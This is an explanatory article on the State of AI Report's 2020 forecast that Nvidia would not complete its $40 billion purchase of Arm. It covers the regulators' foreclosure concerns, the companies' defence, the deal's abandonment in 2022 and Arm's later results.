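# The State of AI Report's 2020 prediction that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm

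## What did the report predict, and why?

On 1 October 2020, the State of AI Report, by the technology investors Ian Hogarth and Nathan Benaich, predicted that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm. Nvidia is an American company best known for graphics chips. Arm, based in Cambridge, England, designs processors that other companies build into products such as phones, cars and servers. Nvidia and Arm's owner, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had announced the $40 billion deal on 13 September. They abandoned it in February 2022, after regulators in the UK, the EU and the US had opposed or challenged it.

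Hogarth and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, made the prediction in one sentence: "NVIDIA does not end up completing its acquisition of Arm." It comes last on a slide headed "8 predictions for the next 12 months", after predictions about ever larger language models, a drug-discovery company going public and the closure of a corporate AI lab. They gave no probability or reasons on the slide and named no regulator. Readers have to infer the reasons from the politics slides earlier in the report and from what Hogarth told the broadcaster CNBC that day.

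The State of AI Report is a yearly review of the field that covers research, talent, industry and politics, and ends with predictions for the coming year. Each edition also grades the previous year's predictions, "to keep us honest". The 2020 edition was the third, a deck of 177 slides. Benaich ran Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Hogarth had co-founded the concert service Songkick and then invested in more than 60 startups. Benaich and his firm also held shares in Graphcore, a British AI chip maker that competed with Nvidia. The report disclosed this on a page of conflicts of interest.

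### What Arm and Nvidia sold

Arm began in 1990 as a spin-out from the British computer maker Acorn. It sold licenses rather than chips. Its customers, called licensees, paid to use its processor designs, or to use its instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) in processors of their own.

Nvidia (2020) explained in slides for investors how Arm's licensing business made money. A chip company pays Arm a licence fee and develops a chip with Arm's technology. It then sells the chip to a device maker and pays Arm a royalty for each one shipped. More than 500 licensees held over 1,765 licences. In the year to March 2020, they shipped 22.8 billion Arm-based chips, and the licensing business had about $1.8 billion in revenue, or roughly eight cents a chip, including licence fees.

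Because Arm earned so little, it needed as many companies as possible to build on its designs, including companies that competed with one another. Nvidia's slides list Qualcomm, Samsung, MediaTek and NXP among the users of Arm technology in cars, and Amazon and Marvell among those using it in servers. Qualcomm could safely depend on Arm because Arm had no chip of its own to favour and nothing to gain from helping Samsung win. People in the industry called this Arm's neutrality, and it continued under SoftBank, which bought Arm for $31.0 billion. Four years after that purchase, SoftBank's notice of the sale, *Sale of All Shares in Subsidiary Arm Limited* (2020), reported that the group had no business relationship with Arm.

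Nvidia would be a different kind of owner because it competed with some of Arm's customers. It mostly sold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips traditionally used to render computer games. By 2020 it was also selling GPUs to data centres as AI hardware, along with networking equipment from Mellanox, which it had just bought, and systems for cars and robots. One of its investor slides showed its products alongside Arm's in three markets (devices, data centres, and a third made up of cars, machines and connected objects) and estimated that together these would be worth $250 billion by 2023. Nvidia presented this as an opportunity, but a company making Arm-based chips for servers or cars could see from the same slide that its supplier would now belong to a competitor.

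### The deal as announced

*Nvidia is buying SoftBank’s Arm chip division in biggest semiconductor deal ever* (King, 2020) reported the price as $40 billion, though this was the maximum, since part of it depended on Arm's later results. The full terms are in Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator that includes the purchase agreement.

| Part of the price | Amount | Terms |
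|---|---|---|
| Cash at signing | $2 billion | A $1.25 billion deposit to SoftBank and $750 million to Arm for a technology licence |
| Cash at closing | $10 billion | To SoftBank and its Vision Fund, which owned a quarter of Arm |
| Nvidia shares at closing | $21.5 billion | About 44.4 million shares, at a 30-day average price of $484.60 |
| Later payment | Up to $5 billion | Half tied to Arm's revenue and half to a measure of its profit, both for the year to March 2022 |
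| Shares for Arm's employees | $1.5 billion | Granted after closing |

The agreement fixed the number of shares, so the price would rise and fall with Nvidia's share price until closing. Nvidia could get its $1.25 billion deposit back only if SoftBank's side broke the agreement, so SoftBank would keep the money if a regulator stopped the sale. Nvidia's management presumably thought approval was much more likely than Hogarth and Benaich did.

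Nvidia made promises to Britain and to Arm's customers in the joint press release, which Arm (2020) also published. Arm would keep its name and Cambridge headquarters, and its intellectual property would stay registered in the UK. Nvidia would add an AI research centre at the Cambridge site, with a supercomputer built on Arm processors, training facilities and an incubator for startups. Nvidia also promised licensees that Arm would "continue to operate its open-licensing model while maintaining the global customer neutrality" behind its success.

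None of this bound Nvidia. The press release's legal notice lists Arm's UK headquarters and the continuation of its business model among the "forward-looking statements", which it describes as "not guarantees of future results". SoftBank gave formal undertakings when it bought Arm in 2016, but they were due to expire in September 2021.

The companies expected the deal to take about 18 months, and SoftBank scheduled the closing for "around March 2022". They first needed approval in the UK, China, the European Union and the United States. Either side could terminate the purchase agreement if the sale had not closed by 13 September 2021, but while approvals were outstanding, this deadline would automatically be extended by three months, up to four times, to September 2022 at the latest. The agreement also did not allow the sale to close before 1 October 2021.

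Hogarth and Benaich published on 1 October 2020 under the heading "for the next 12 months", so their year ended on the first day Nvidia was allowed to complete the purchase. If they meant only that the deal would not close within the year, the prediction was already almost certain to come true, and anyone could have checked this in a filing then two weeks old. The words "does not end up completing" suggest a bolder claim, that the deal would never close. Their reasons make sense only for the bolder claim, because each is a reason for governments to stop the sale and none is about delay.

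### AI nationalism and the new takeover laws

The main idea behind the forecast had appeared in *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth's essay of June 2018. He argued that rapid progress in machine learning would create instability within and between countries and force governments to act. He expected an arms race in which states would support national champions, compete for talent and "block takeovers by foreign firms". He used DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought, as a detailed example.

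The Arm forecast was a second attempt at an earlier prediction, this time about a named deal. The first State of AI Report, in 2018, predicted that the government of an OECD country (a member of a group of mostly rich democracies) would block a US or Chinese technology company from buying a leading machine-learning company worth more than $100 million. The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the result as "Did not happen."

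By 2020 Hogarth and Benaich believed that the law was catching up with them. On a slide about AI nationalism they listed three countries that had widened their powers over takeovers:

- The UK had extended its powers to intervene in mergers on public interest grounds, so that ministers could examine the purchase of an AI company with revenues of as little as £1 million.
- Germany had passed a law allowing its government to review or block investments by non-EU companies in robotics, AI and semiconductors. The stake that could trigger a review fell from 25% to 10%.
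- Japan had begun to require foreign investors to report to the government, and undergo inspection, when they bought 10% or more of a listed Japanese company or any shares in an unlisted one.

The list is weaker evidence about Arm than it seems. The German and Japanese rules protected German and Japanese companies, and Arm was British. The new British threshold mattered for small targets, and Arm had sales of £1.49 billion. Ministers also didn't need the change, because they had been able to scrutinise mergers involving the designs of computer processors since June 2018, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in a note on the deal. The firm also wrote that the UK government had never blocked a transaction on public interest grounds, which is evidence against the forecast. It thought the government might instead ask Nvidia to turn its promises on Cambridge into statutory undertakings.

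So the laws were more a sign of the political mood than a means of blocking the deal, and Hogarth and Benaich treated them in roughly that way. In their summary of the year, they wrote that nations were passing such laws and that Arm "will be a key test". Another slide compared the deal with a list of earlier cross-border chip takeovers, most of which governments had stopped. Calling Arm a test left the outcome open, and they did not argue anywhere in the politics slides that the deal was bound to be blocked.

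They also seem to have written these slides before they knew the terms. One refers to the "reported potential acquisition" of Arm and another to its "likely sale", although Nvidia had signed the deal by the publication date. The slides don't cover Nvidia's promises, the timetable or the conditions in the contract.

### Hauser's objections

The report's most specific case against the deal came from Hermann Hauser, who had helped spin Arm out of Acorn and later became a well-known technology investor. Hogarth and Benaich gave him his own slide. They found his opposition notable because European investors had until recently been mostly happy to see American companies buy their startups.

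Hauser expected heavy job losses in Britain and cited as a precedent Icera, a Bristol chip company that Nvidia bought in 2011. Two days after the announcement, Converge Digest's *Co-founder of ARM urges UK to block sale to NVIDIA* (2020) reported on his open letter to the prime minister. He wrote that Cambridge, Manchester, Belfast, Glasgow, Sheffield and Warwick would suffer once Arm's headquarters left the country. Nvidia had promised to keep the headquarters in Britain, so this argument depended on how much one trusted that promise.

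He also argued that the sale would destroy Arm's neutrality and hurt the European licensees that competed with Nvidia. Even if Nvidia acted in good faith when it bought Arm, it would have a reason to treat rival chipmakers worse because it sells chips itself. Licensees planning products several years ahead would have to take that into account.

His remaining objection was that Nvidia's ownership would bring Arm under the oversight of CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and that Washington could then forbid particular companies to use Arm's designs. He thought Arm would become a US trade weapon and might end up split into an American Arm and a Chinese one. He was slightly wrong about the mechanism, since CFIUS screens foreign purchases of American businesses and does not decide who may buy American technology. His concern still holds, because the US can restrict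 those sales through export licensing. The same report described how the US had used export rules to cut the Chinese phone maker Huawei off from its chip supply, by requiring foreign manufacturers that used American equipment to get a US licence before selling Huawei certain chips.

Opposition politicians were also pressing the government by then. Labour, the main opposition party, asked for legally binding assurances that Arm would keep its headquarters in the UK. On 21 September Daniel Zeichner, the Labour member of parliament for Cambridge, also called for legal guarantees on jobs and Arm's business model. The government could have met these demands by approving the sale with conditions, whereas Hauser wanted the sale stopped.

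### What Hogarth told CNBC

Hogarth explained the forecast on the day of publication, in CNBC's *Tech investors predict Nvidia’s $40 billion Arm acquisition will be blocked* (2020). "We wouldn't be surprised at all if it was blocked by somebody," he said. As in his essay, he said that talk of "technological sovereignty", a country's control over the technology it depends on, had grown over the previous few years, and that governments seemed "a lot less afraid" of having that conversation.

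CNBC's headline was firmer than what Benaich and Hogarth said, and Benaich was more guarded about the odds. The prediction as written could come true without anyone blocking the sale, for example if Nvidia lost patience, SoftBank found a better offer, or the two sides withdrew before a regulator ruled. CNBC named two British bodies that could stop the sale, the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers for their effect on competition. Hogarth declined to choose between them, or between Britain and anyone else. "We're not making a call on which actor does it," he said.

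## Why did regulators object to Nvidia owning Arm?

Competition authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union all made much the same argument against the deal. Nvidia would own a supplier that its rivals could not easily replace, and it could gain by treating those rivals badly. This argument resembled Hauser's point about neutrality and had little to do with the technological sovereignty that Hogarth had stressed to CNBC, although the UK government also raised national security.

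Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), a law firm's note on the American case, pointed out that Nvidia and Arm did not compete with each other. The merger was vertical, meaning it would have joined a supplier with a company that uses what it supplies. Such a merger leaves the number of competitors unchanged, so a regulator who objects has to explain how it would cause harm. The usual explanation is foreclosure, in which the merged company harms its rivals by refusing to supply an input they need (total foreclosure) or by making it more expensive or worse (partial foreclosure).

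### The foreclosure argument

The fullest version of the argument is in the CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021), the report on its Phase 1 review, the short first stage of a British merger investigation. The CMA asked three questions, and its case required a yes to each: whether the merged company could harm Nvidia's rivals by restricting their access to Arm's designs, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition as a whole would suffer as a result.

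Restricting rivals' access to Arm's technology would lose the merged company licensing income, but it could still be profitable if enough of the rivals' customers bought from Nvidia instead. Suppose that Arm earns $2 on every server chip a licensee sells, and that Nvidia makes a profit of $500 on every server chip of its own. Both numbers are invented, because the CMA redacted the real ones as confidential. If the merged company refuses a licence for a rival chip that would have sold a million units, it loses $2 million. It earns that back if the rival's customers buy 4,000 chips from Nvidia instead. In this example, restriction is profitable once Nvidia gains more than 0.4% of the rival's lost sales.

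In general, refusing a customer is profitable when *s* × *m* > *r*, where *s* is the share of lost chips that turn into Nvidia sales, *m* is Nvidia's profit per sale and *r* is the licence income lost per chip. An independent Arm sells no chips, so its *m* is zero and refusing a customer only loses it licence income. After the merger, refusing a customer could also increase Nvidia's chip profits, even if nobody at Nvidia had planned this.

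The example leaves out two complications. Nvidia might have to wait years for the extra sales, but this has a small effect. With a five-year wait and a 10% annual discount rate, $500 is worth about $310 today, and the threshold rises only to 0.64%. More seriously, refusing one licensee might frighten the rest into leaving, and the merged company would then lose their payments too. To replace all of Arm's $1.8 billion a year in licensing revenue, Nvidia would need 3.6 million extra sales a year at the invented $500 each. Whether refusing a licensee would be profitable therefore depends heavily on whether the merged company could target individual licensees and whether the others had alternatives to Arm.

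### What the CMA found

Arm's position was strongest in smart network cards, which connect the servers in a data centre and take over networking, storage and security work from their main processors. Nvidia sold these cards through Mellanox. The CMA found that Arm had long supplied nearly 100% of the processor designs used in them. Even Intel, which has its own processor designs, used Arm's in its cards.

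The evidence was weaker for data-centre CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run a server's software). Arm-based chips had less than 5% of that market in 2020, and nearly all the rest used x86, the instruction set of Intel and its competitor AMD. The CMA put little weight on Arm's share because it expected the share to grow. SoftBank's 2020 annual report forecast that it would pass 25% by 2028. This isn't strong evidence, since SoftBank owned Arm, but SoftBank couldn't easily disown a forecast it had given its investors. The research firm Wikibon predicted more than 70% by 2030. Nvidia and Arm replied that Arm's internal forecasts from June 2020 were already out of date.

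The CMA also asked chip makers what they would do without Arm. Almost all of those that made data-centre CPUs rated the other licensors as weak alternatives, both then and for the next five years. One said RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use for free, was at least five years behind. Switching would also mean redesigning hardware and rewriting software.

Existing licences gave some protection, but the merged company could keep future designs for itself, turn away newcomers or refuse to renew licences when they expired. It could also raise fees, delay rivals' access to new designs or give them worse technical support. Arm provided some of that support at its discretion, so licensees' contracts did not guarantee all of it.

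Nvidia and Arm argued that Arm could not aim such measures at particular rivals because it didn't know what licensees used its designs for. But many licensees told the CMA that they gave Arm this information. Arm also developed some products for particular uses, such as its Neoverse designs for cloud computing. The companies also argued that Arm was not really neutral, since large licensees already had more influence over its plans. The CMA took this as evidence that Arm could treat licensees differently.

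The CMA concluded that finished chips earned far more than Arm's licences, and that Nvidia was well placed to win chip sales. Nvidia's share of smart network card sales by value had risen from under 5% in 2018 to between 10% and 20% in 2020. The CMA gave limited weight to Nvidia's statements that it would keep Arm's licensing open, because Nvidia had made them either after announcing the deal or to its own board at a time when it probably expected regulators to read them.

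Finally, the CMA considered the effect on competition. It saw Arm-based chips as a growing threat to Intel and AMD, which did not need Arm to make server CPUs and so could not be harmed by foreclosure in that market. It thought that weakening the firms developing Arm-based chips would leave customers with higher prices, less choice and less innovation.

At this stage the CMA needed to find only a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition. That finding justified a longer investigation, but it was much weaker than a finding that Nvidia would probably have shut anyone out.

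### Making rivals' chips work worse

A separate CMA concern stemmed from Nvidia's existing market power. Nvidia had held more than 90% of sales of data-centre GPUs for three years running. Customers increasingly used these alongside CPUs and smart network cards, and a SoftBank document called the three kinds of chip the "holy trinity" of computing. Owning Arm would give Nvidia a strong position in all three.

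Regulators feared that Nvidia would make its own CPUs and GPUs work especially well together and make other combinations work badly. Nvidia could adapt Arm's instruction set to suit CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs, or withhold the driver software that lets another company's CPU work with an Nvidia GPU. Other makers of Arm-based CPUs would lose sales if their chips ran poorly with the GPU most customers wanted, and competing GPU makers would lose sales if their products ran poorly with Arm-based CPUs.

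Nvidia and Arm answered that customers themselves design the connections around Arm's processor and the industry relies on common standards for linking chips. The CMA replied that compatibility is a matter of degree. Nvidia was already planning to link its own chips through NVLink, a proprietary connection.

The concern that Nvidia would favour its own combinations of products seems the weaker part of the case, because Nvidia already controlled its GPUs, CUDA and NVLink and could have done this without buying Arm. The CMA answered that owning Arm would give Nvidia additional means to do it, which is plausible but harder to show than the dependence of smart network cards on Arm.

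### Three regulators, three lists of markets

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal over concerns about three markets. *Mergers* (2021), the European Commission's press release opening its in-depth investigation, listed seven. The CMA also identified seven, but its list differed slightly from the Commission's.

| Market | CMA | FTC | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre CPUs | Yes | Only Arm-based CPUs for cloud providers | Yes |
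| Smart network cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data-centre GPUs | Yes | No | No |
| Chips for driver assistance in cars | Yes | Yes, for advanced systems in passenger cars | Yes |
| Chips for in-car information and entertainment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips for high-performance connected devices, such as robots | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips for games consoles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips for ordinary PCs | Undecided | No | Yes |

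The FTC's list is shorter partly because the agency was preparing for a trial, where it would have to prove its claims about each market. Its definition of the CPU market also helped its case. It counted only Arm-based CPUs for cloud providers, which excluded Intel and AMD, so it had only to show harm among companies that depended on Arm. If the market had included all data-centre CPUs, Nvidia could have pointed out that Intel and AMD had nearly all of it. Nvidia would no doubt have fought the FTC's definition in court.

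None of the three had reached a final finding. The FTC had made allegations, and the Commission called its concerns preliminary.

### Confidential plans and abandoned research

Regulators saw two other ways the merger could do harm, even if Nvidia refused no one a licence. The first involved licensees' confidential information. Licensees needed Arm's help to design, test and debug their chips, so they told it about unannounced products. According to the FTC, they did this because Arm was neutral, the "Switzerland" of the industry. After the merger, a competitor would own Arm. The CMA thought Nvidia could use the information to see what rivals were developing and launch similar products first. The European Commission worried that licensees would stop sharing information, which would slow innovation even if Nvidia never misused any.

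The second harm concerned Arm's research. An independent Arm would develop a feature if enough licensees would pay for it. The FTC alleged that the merged company would have less reason to do so if the feature was likely to hurt Nvidia. The Commission also suspected that Arm would move research money towards whatever earned Nvidia the most, which would hurt companies that relied on Arm's other designs. A regulator would find this very hard to detect, because no customer could complain of being refused a design that Arm had never started.

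### The companies' defence

Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm defended the deal in two filings in December 2021. Nvidia and Arm's *Initial Submission* (2021) answered the CMA's report and the government's decision to order a fuller investigation. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm's *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021) replied to the FTC.

Nvidia and Arm mainly argued that the regulators had overestimated Arm's market power. Intel and AMD supplied more than 95% of data-centre CPUs, and programmers had written an enormous amount of software for x86. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Marvell had all tried to sell Arm-based server chips and given up. Nvidia and Arm also asked why Arm's profits were so far behind those of its customers if it had as much market power as the CMA believed.

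Nvidia and Arm also argued that rivals had alternatives. In March 2021 Intel announced that it would start licensing x86 designs to other companies. The CMA had doubted that many chip designers would want to depend on a competitor, but Nvidia and Arm replied that dozens of customers were already talking to Intel. Several companies were developing RISC-V processors for servers. Smart network cards, where Arm's share was highest, did not need Arm's latest designs, because Intel and AMD were using one about ten years old. This last point is a good one, since rivals that can manage with an old design have less to fear from losing access to new ones.

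Contracts would slow any attempt at foreclosure, because licensees often had the right to design new chips for two to seven years and could keep making those chips forever. Nvidia would therefore lose licence income immediately in return for chip sales that might come years later, if at all. It would also anger companies that bought its own products. Nvidia and Arm added that the CMA had not identified any Nvidia document setting out a plan for such a strategy.

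Nvidia said its motive was to increase competition in CPUs. It sold GPUs, which work alongside CPUs, and had no data-centre CPU on the market, although it was developing one called Grace. More and cheaper CPUs would mean more servers that could use its GPUs. Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm argued that Nvidia would have to license Arm's designs to as many companies as possible to create a serious alternative to x86.

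This makes sense for CPUs, at least before Grace arrived. It works less well for smart network cards and car chips, where Nvidia already competed directly with other licensees. Shutting out licensees would also become more tempting if Nvidia made Arm a strong alternative to x86, because more companies would then depend on Arm. The CMA was worried about that future market, so Arm's small share in 2020 only partly addressed its concern.

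Nvidia and Arm also argued that Arm would be worse off without the deal. SoftBank intended to sell Arm regardless, and the alternative was a stock-market listing, which it had considered and rejected in 2019 and again in early 2020. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said that the pressure for short-term growth and profit would "suffocate our ability to invest". The companies warned that shareholders would make Arm cut costs and concentrate on phones and small connected devices, leaving data centres and PCs to Intel, AMD and a few rich companies with their own designs.

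The CMA had already rejected an earlier version of this argument. Arm's board had seen forecasts that Arm's data-centre business would grow strongly without Nvidia, and the $40 billion price was hard to reconcile with a company that could not grow by itself. The companies said the price might reflect what Nvidia would add to Arm, but gave the CMA no evidence for this.

### Which companies took which side

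MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell publicly supported the deal, while Qualcomm was its most prominent opponent. Nvidia and Arm attributed the split to the kind of licence each company used. They argued that companies using Arm's finished designs would benefit if Nvidia paid for better ones. Qualcomm was moving towards designing its own processors, and had paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a startup with a team of processor designers. Nvidia and Arm said a weaker Arm would suit Qualcomm because its competitor MediaTek used Arm's designs.

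That explanation is too simple. The same submission lists Marvell among the companies that design their own processors. Qualcomm also had reason to worry, because it still used some of Arm's finished designs and competed with Nvidia in chips for connected devices. Broadcom and Marvell, which supported the deal, both made smart network cards with Arm's designs, so they were among the companies most likely to be harmed by foreclosure. Their support is therefore some evidence against the regulators' concerns, though the CMA noted that supporters also mentioned a need for assurances and safeguards.

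Google and Microsoft reportedly opposed the deal too. Both ran large cloud data centres, so they had an interest in keeping a choice of chip suppliers. Google also designed its own AI chips, which one company told the CMA were the only exception to Nvidia's dominance in machine learning.

Graphcore, the chip maker in which Benaich held shares, objected that the deal was anti-competitive and could limit other companies' access to Arm's designs. Graphcore had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Nvidia had named it to the CMA as a competitor, and the CMA thought this gave Nvidia a reason to weaken it. Hauser, the State of AI Report's most prominent critic of the deal, had also invested in Graphcore and stood to gain if the deal failed.

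### The promises Nvidia offered

Nvidia tried to meet the objections with behavioural remedies, which are binding promises about how a merged company will act. It offered the CMA an open licensing system with equal access for all licensees, compatibility with other companies' products and protection for confidential information.

The CMA rejected Nvidia's promises. It doubted that anyone could write them clearly enough to last, because the contracts were complicated and the markets were changing quickly. Nvidia might find ways around them, and regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. A promise of equal technical support, for example, would be hard to check because an outsider could hardly tell whether Arm's engineers were answering a rival's questions a little more slowly than Nvidia's. At Phase 1 the CMA could accept only a clear-cut solution, and it did not think selling off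 part of Arm's licensing business would provide one either.

Nvidia offered commitments to the European Commission in October 2021. The Commission said the commitments addressed some of its concerns but were not enough to clearly remove its serious doubts. It did not ask other companies in the market about them.

The December filings describe a more elaborate plan. A new Arm Licensing Company, in which Nvidia would be a minority shareholder without control, would handle all licensing of Arm's processor designs outside China. It would have to offer every company non-discriminatory terms and the same level of technical support as before. Firewalls would keep licensees' secrets from Nvidia, and licensees could get new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers. Nvidia would also license out any Arm-based processors it designed.

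Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm pointed out that this was more than Arm offered at the time, and that an independent Arm would be free to favour whichever customers paid best. They had a point, since Qualcomm later complained to regulators that Arm, still independent of Nvidia, was restricting access to its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank’s Ampere Takeover Faces Closer Scrutiny From FTC*.

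The plan largely addressed the fears about refused licences and leaked secrets, but it did much less about the direction of Arm's research. Nvidia promised to spend more on research and to support Arm's existing product plans, but it would still own the part of Arm that designed processors. Arm could therefore stop designing what a rival needed, even if that rival had equal access to everything Arm did design.

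## How did the deal collapse, and what became of Arm?

Nvidia and SoftBank called off the sale on 8 February 2022, almost 17 months after signing. No authority had prohibited it. Britain and the European Union were still investigating, the FTC was preparing for a trial six months away, and China's regulator had apparently not started its formal review.

### Britain's two-stage review

The CMA invited comments on the deal on 6 January 2021, before opening a formal investigation. On 19 April, the government intervened over national security, when the Secretary of State in charge of digital and media policy issued a formal notice that the deal raised public interest concerns. *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*, the CMA's public record of the case, explains that the CMA would still assess competition, but the minister would now decide whether the deal needed a Phase 2 investigation and, ultimately,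 whether it was against the public interest.

The CMA delivered its Phase 1 report on 20 July. Nadine Dorries, who had since taken over as Secretary of State, waited until 16 November to order a Phase 2 investigation on competition and security grounds. Her order gave four members of the CMA's independent panel 24 weeks, until 2 May 2022, to investigate and report back to her, with a possible eight-week extension. It did not block the deal. Phase 1 had required only a realistic prospect of harm, but the panel had to decide whether harm was more likely than not.

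### What was the security concern?

In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Dorries (2021) explained why Arm mattered to national security. Its technology was in so many devices, and so many companies could license it, that the security of those devices was "uniquely important" to the UK. The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited* (2021), a statement of the issues for Phase 2, lists the five concerns she had referred:

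- Weaker competition could make products less secure, because companies would have less reason to innovate or because there would be fewer kinds of product.
- It could also affect the secure development of instruction sets.
- If Arm lost its neutrality, companies might give security a lower priority, even in markets where it was critical.
- Regulatory processes could change who governed Arm's subsidiaries and raise doubts about where its designs came from.
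- Britain could lose some of its freedom to develop, operate or support defence and security systems that use Arm's technology.

The first three depend largely on the competition case. The last is closest to the technological sovereignty Hogarth had talked about. Britain could lose that freedom if Washington decided who used Arm's designs, as Hauser feared. But the CMA did not publish the reasoning behind any of the five, because the government had it redact that section as confidential, so outsiders can't judge how serious the security case was.

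The law gave ministers wide discretion. The Enterprise Act, which governs British mergers, requires a loss of competition to be "substantial", but it does not define national security or specify how large a security risk must be. Ministers also had little precedent to follow. According to fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment, this was the first deal to enter a Phase 2 national security review in the UK.

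### Brussels and Washington

Nvidia formally notified the European Commission of the deal on 8 September 2021, almost a year after signing it. The Commission clears the vast majority of mergers in a first review that generally lasts 25 working days, but on 27 October it opened an in-depth investigation into this one. It gave itself 90 working days, until 15 March 2022, to reach a decision, and said the investigation did not prejudge the result. MergerLinks (2020), a database of company takeovers, records that the Commission halted the investigation on 6 December while it waited for more information, so the deadline would probably have moved past 15 March.

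The FTC went further on 2 December 2021, when its commissioners voted 4–0 to issue a complaint against the deal, with a trial to begin on 9 August 2022. The FTC makes such an accusation when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law and thinks a case would be in the public interest. A judge within the agency would hear the case, and the losing side could appeal to the commissioners and later to a federal court.

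Nvidia said it would fight the FTC's lawsuit. AnandTech's *United States FTC Files Lawsuit to Block NVIDIA-Arm Acquisition* (2021) pointed out that even a win would come late, since the trial would start almost half a year after Nvidia had originally expected to own Arm, and nobody knew how long a verdict would take.

### China's unopened file

Less is known about the Chinese review. Nvidia filed its application with the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) in the spring of 2021. On 22 December, MLex's *Nvidia-Arm merger filing in China still awaiting acceptance from SAMR* (2021) reported that SAMR had still not formally accepted it, so the 180-day assessment period, which begins only on acceptance, had not started. There is no sign that SAMR ever published a decision.

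Chinese chipmakers had urged Beijing to investigate the deal. They objected that an American company would control technology that many of the world's phones and data centres depended on, according to CPI, a competition-law news service summarising a *Financial Times* report. The American export rules against Huawei gave them good reason to worry. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, expected the Chinese review to be long and thorough but remained confident the deal would go through.

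*Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes how China's regulator, SAMR, investigated Nvidia's earlier purchase of Mellanox for a year before approving it with conditions in April 2020. In practice, the 180-day limit did little to constrain the review, which ran into a second cycle. SAMR had also spent about 18 months reviewing Qualcomm's attempt to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which Qualcomm abandoned in 2018 without Chinese approval.

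### What the companies lost and kept

NVIDIA and SoftBank Group (2022) announced that they had ended the agreement because of "significant regulatory challenges", despite good-faith efforts to complete the deal. They did not name a regulator.

SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion deposit. SoftBank Group's *Termination of Agreement to Sell All Shares in Subsidiary Arm* (2022) stated that the company would book the money as profit, with a quarter belonging to its Vision Fund. Nvidia told investors it planned to record a $1.36 billion charge, including the lost deposit. It kept its 20-year Arm licence, for which it had paid $750 million at signing, so it could continue building Arm-based processors, including Grace.

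The withdrawal also ended the British and American cases. The CMA cancelled its investigation before the hearings it had planned for February. The UK government's *Statement on the CMA's investigation in to the Arm takeover by Nvidia* (2022) confirmed that the minister would not receive a final report. The FTC dismissed its complaint. The regulators' claims about foreclosure therefore never went to a judgment.

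### Which obstacle was decisive?

The purchase agreement is the best guide here. With every automatic extension, it would run until 13 September 2022.

| Authority | Position when the deal ended | Remaining timetable |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Phase 2, before the main hearings | CMA report by 2 May, or late June with an extension, then the minister's decision |
| European Union | In-depth investigation, halted in December | Decision by 15 March, if the halt caused no delay |
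| United States | Complaint issued | Trial to begin on 9 August |
| China | Application not accepted as of 22 December | 180 days from acceptance, possibly followed by another cycle |

Britain and the EU could both have approved the deal before the agreement's final deadline, but the FTC's trial was due to start only five weeks before that date. The trial, a written decision and any appeal would almost certainly have taken longer. Nvidia and SoftBank could have agreed to extend the contract, but they would then have worked for another year or so on a deal that three other authorities might still have stopped.

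The FTC's lawsuit looks like the most important obstacle. The agency stressed its role in its statement on the withdrawal, saying this was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger during litigation, though it had an interest in taking credit.

China is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. To finish a single 180-day review by 13 September, SAMR, its antitrust regulator, would have had to accept the application by the middle of March. It could have ended the deal by waiting, without explaining why. The companies may also have given up because of the combined odds. If Nvidia had thought each of the four authorities had a 70% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance of all four approving would have been only 24%. The 70% figure is invented, and the authorities were in fact cooperating with one another, but the example shows how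 the deal could have been unlikely to succeed even if no single regulator was certain to block it.

Price is a less convincing explanation for the collapse. Nvidia's share price had roughly doubled since the signing, and the number of shares in the deal was fixed, so SoftBank was giving up a deal worth far more than the original $40 billion.

### Did a listed Arm have to cut back?

In December 2021 the companies had warned that a stock-market listing would force Arm to cut costs and retreat from data centres and PCs. When the deal ended and they needed to sell shares, SoftBank and Arm instead forecast "record revenues and record profits" and a business that would innovate on "an accelerating basis", words the FTC pointedly quoted. SoftBank Group added that Arm's revenues and profits had been growing strongly for two years. Both accounts were self-serving, and it's hard to see how both could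 have been right.

SoftBank had hoped to list Arm by March 2023 but listed it that September, on Nasdaq, at $51 a share. This valued Arm at more than $50 billion, above Nvidia's original price. SoftBank kept about 90% of the company. Nvidia later disclosed a stake, worth well under 1% of Arm in early 2024.

Arm has since grown quickly. In *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, Hsiao (2026) reported record revenue of $1.44 billion for the three months to September 2026. Arm's licensing business had made about $1.8 billion in the whole year to March 2020. Most of the latest increase came from new licensing deals, while royalties grew more slowly.

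Research spending has risen too. According to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, Arm spent $857 million on research and development in those three months, or 59% of its revenue. On a narrower measure that excludes certain costs, it spent $547 million, 17% more than a year earlier. Net profit fell 45% to $130 million. Heavy research spending alongside falling reported profit is nearly the opposite of what the companies had predicted.

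Arm also grew in data centres, where its royalties doubled in a year. It reported that its technology's share of servers at the largest cloud companies had risen from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and that about 20% of PCs shipped worldwide were Arm-based. The CMA was right to expect strong growth in data centres, although its 2020 figure of under 5% is not comparable with Arm's because it covers the whole data-centre CPU market, not only the largest cloud companies.

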